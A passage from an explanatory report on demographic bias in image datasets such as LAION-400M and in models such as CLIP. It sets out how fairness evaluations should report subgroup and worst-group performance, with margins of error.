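A group can be common in a dataset and still appear mostly in degrading or stereotyped contexts. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured how often groups appear and in what contexts, across about 400 million captioned web images. It used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people.

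Men made up about 42% of these people and women 35%, with the rest unclear or mixed. To compare content as well as share, Girrbach and colleagues searched for captions containing any of 63 crime-related words. People whom the classifiers labelled Middle Eastern appeared with these captions about three times as often as expected from their share of the dataset, those labelled Black 1.5 times as often, and those labelled White 22% less often.

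Adding more pictures of Middle Eastern people from the same sources would raise their share but would not weaken their association with crime. A larger share doesn't prevent this kind of association, since men are more common than women and still appear with crime words 57% more often than expected.

Such associations carry over into models. For more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", Girrbach and colleagues measured how often the word occurred with pictures of women and how closely CLIP associated it with women. A straight line relating the two accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias, depending on the test images. Results were similar for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but inconclusive for race. The analysis is correlational because they did not retrain a model on altered captions. CLIP learns from captions as well as images, so the figures do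 not apply directly to SimCLR, which learns only from images.

### What an evaluation would have to report

Reporting accuracy for each combination of class and group, here occupation and gender, would reveal both failures in the biographies. Results by gender alone would not show that the classifier gets paralegals wrong whatever their gender, and results by occupation alone would not show the gender gap among DJs. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) follows a common practice in medicine by reporting how far each group's ROC-AUC is from the overall figure, by sex, age, race and X-ray view. These differences show which groups the model does relatively worse on, but not how many sick people in each group it would miss.

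How well a model performs on each group matters as well as the gap between groups. In *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025), DINOv2 had no significant gaps between groups by sex or age, but it also had the lowest median score of the models compared. Reporting the worst group's accuracy helps avoid mistaking a small gap for good performance. It also shows changes that the average hides. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), the choice of balancing method barely changed average accuracy on two image datasets but dramatically changed accuracy in the worst group.

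The worst result among many small groups can be low by chance, so it should be reported with the group's size and a margin of error. In GLOBEM, a supervised model had an ROC-AUC of 0.25 on one gender group, with an interval from 0 to 0.6. Test sets balanced across groups of people are often small too. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) balanced a chest X-ray test set by race and gender, which left 450 images, or 90 for each disease. If those 90 were divided equally among six groups, each group would have 15, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 15 images has a standard error of about 10 points.

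A confusion matrix counts how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class. Evaluators would catch the case of the surgeons if they made a separate matrix for each gender. These matrices are also the most direct way to see whether the classifier often mistakes a rare class for a particular common one.

A few-shot probe would reveal damage that having many labels would compensate for, as it did on CIFAR-10. With people, it makes sense to draw one sample with equal numbers from each group and another with the natural proportions. BIASBIOS has about 1,600 paralegals, so a natural 1% sample would contain about 16, including only two or three men. Yfantidou and colleagues used equal numbers, with 10 to 150 labelled patients per ethnic group. From about 40 patients upwards, the self-supervised model's parity improved faster than the supervised model's.

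It is impossible to determine from any of these reports whether a group does badly because it is rare or because its cases are harder. Separating the two requires a comparison with balanced pretraining data, and balancing the data requires group labels, which may be missing or too sensitive to collect. Where labels exist, balancing a single occupation may be enough. Researchers could choose an occupation with many biographies of both men and women, cut the women's biographies to 1%, and retrain the encoder with everything else unchanged. If the representations of women in that occupation then moved towards those of women in a related occupation, scarcity would be the cause, because the wording of the biographies would be the same in both runs.
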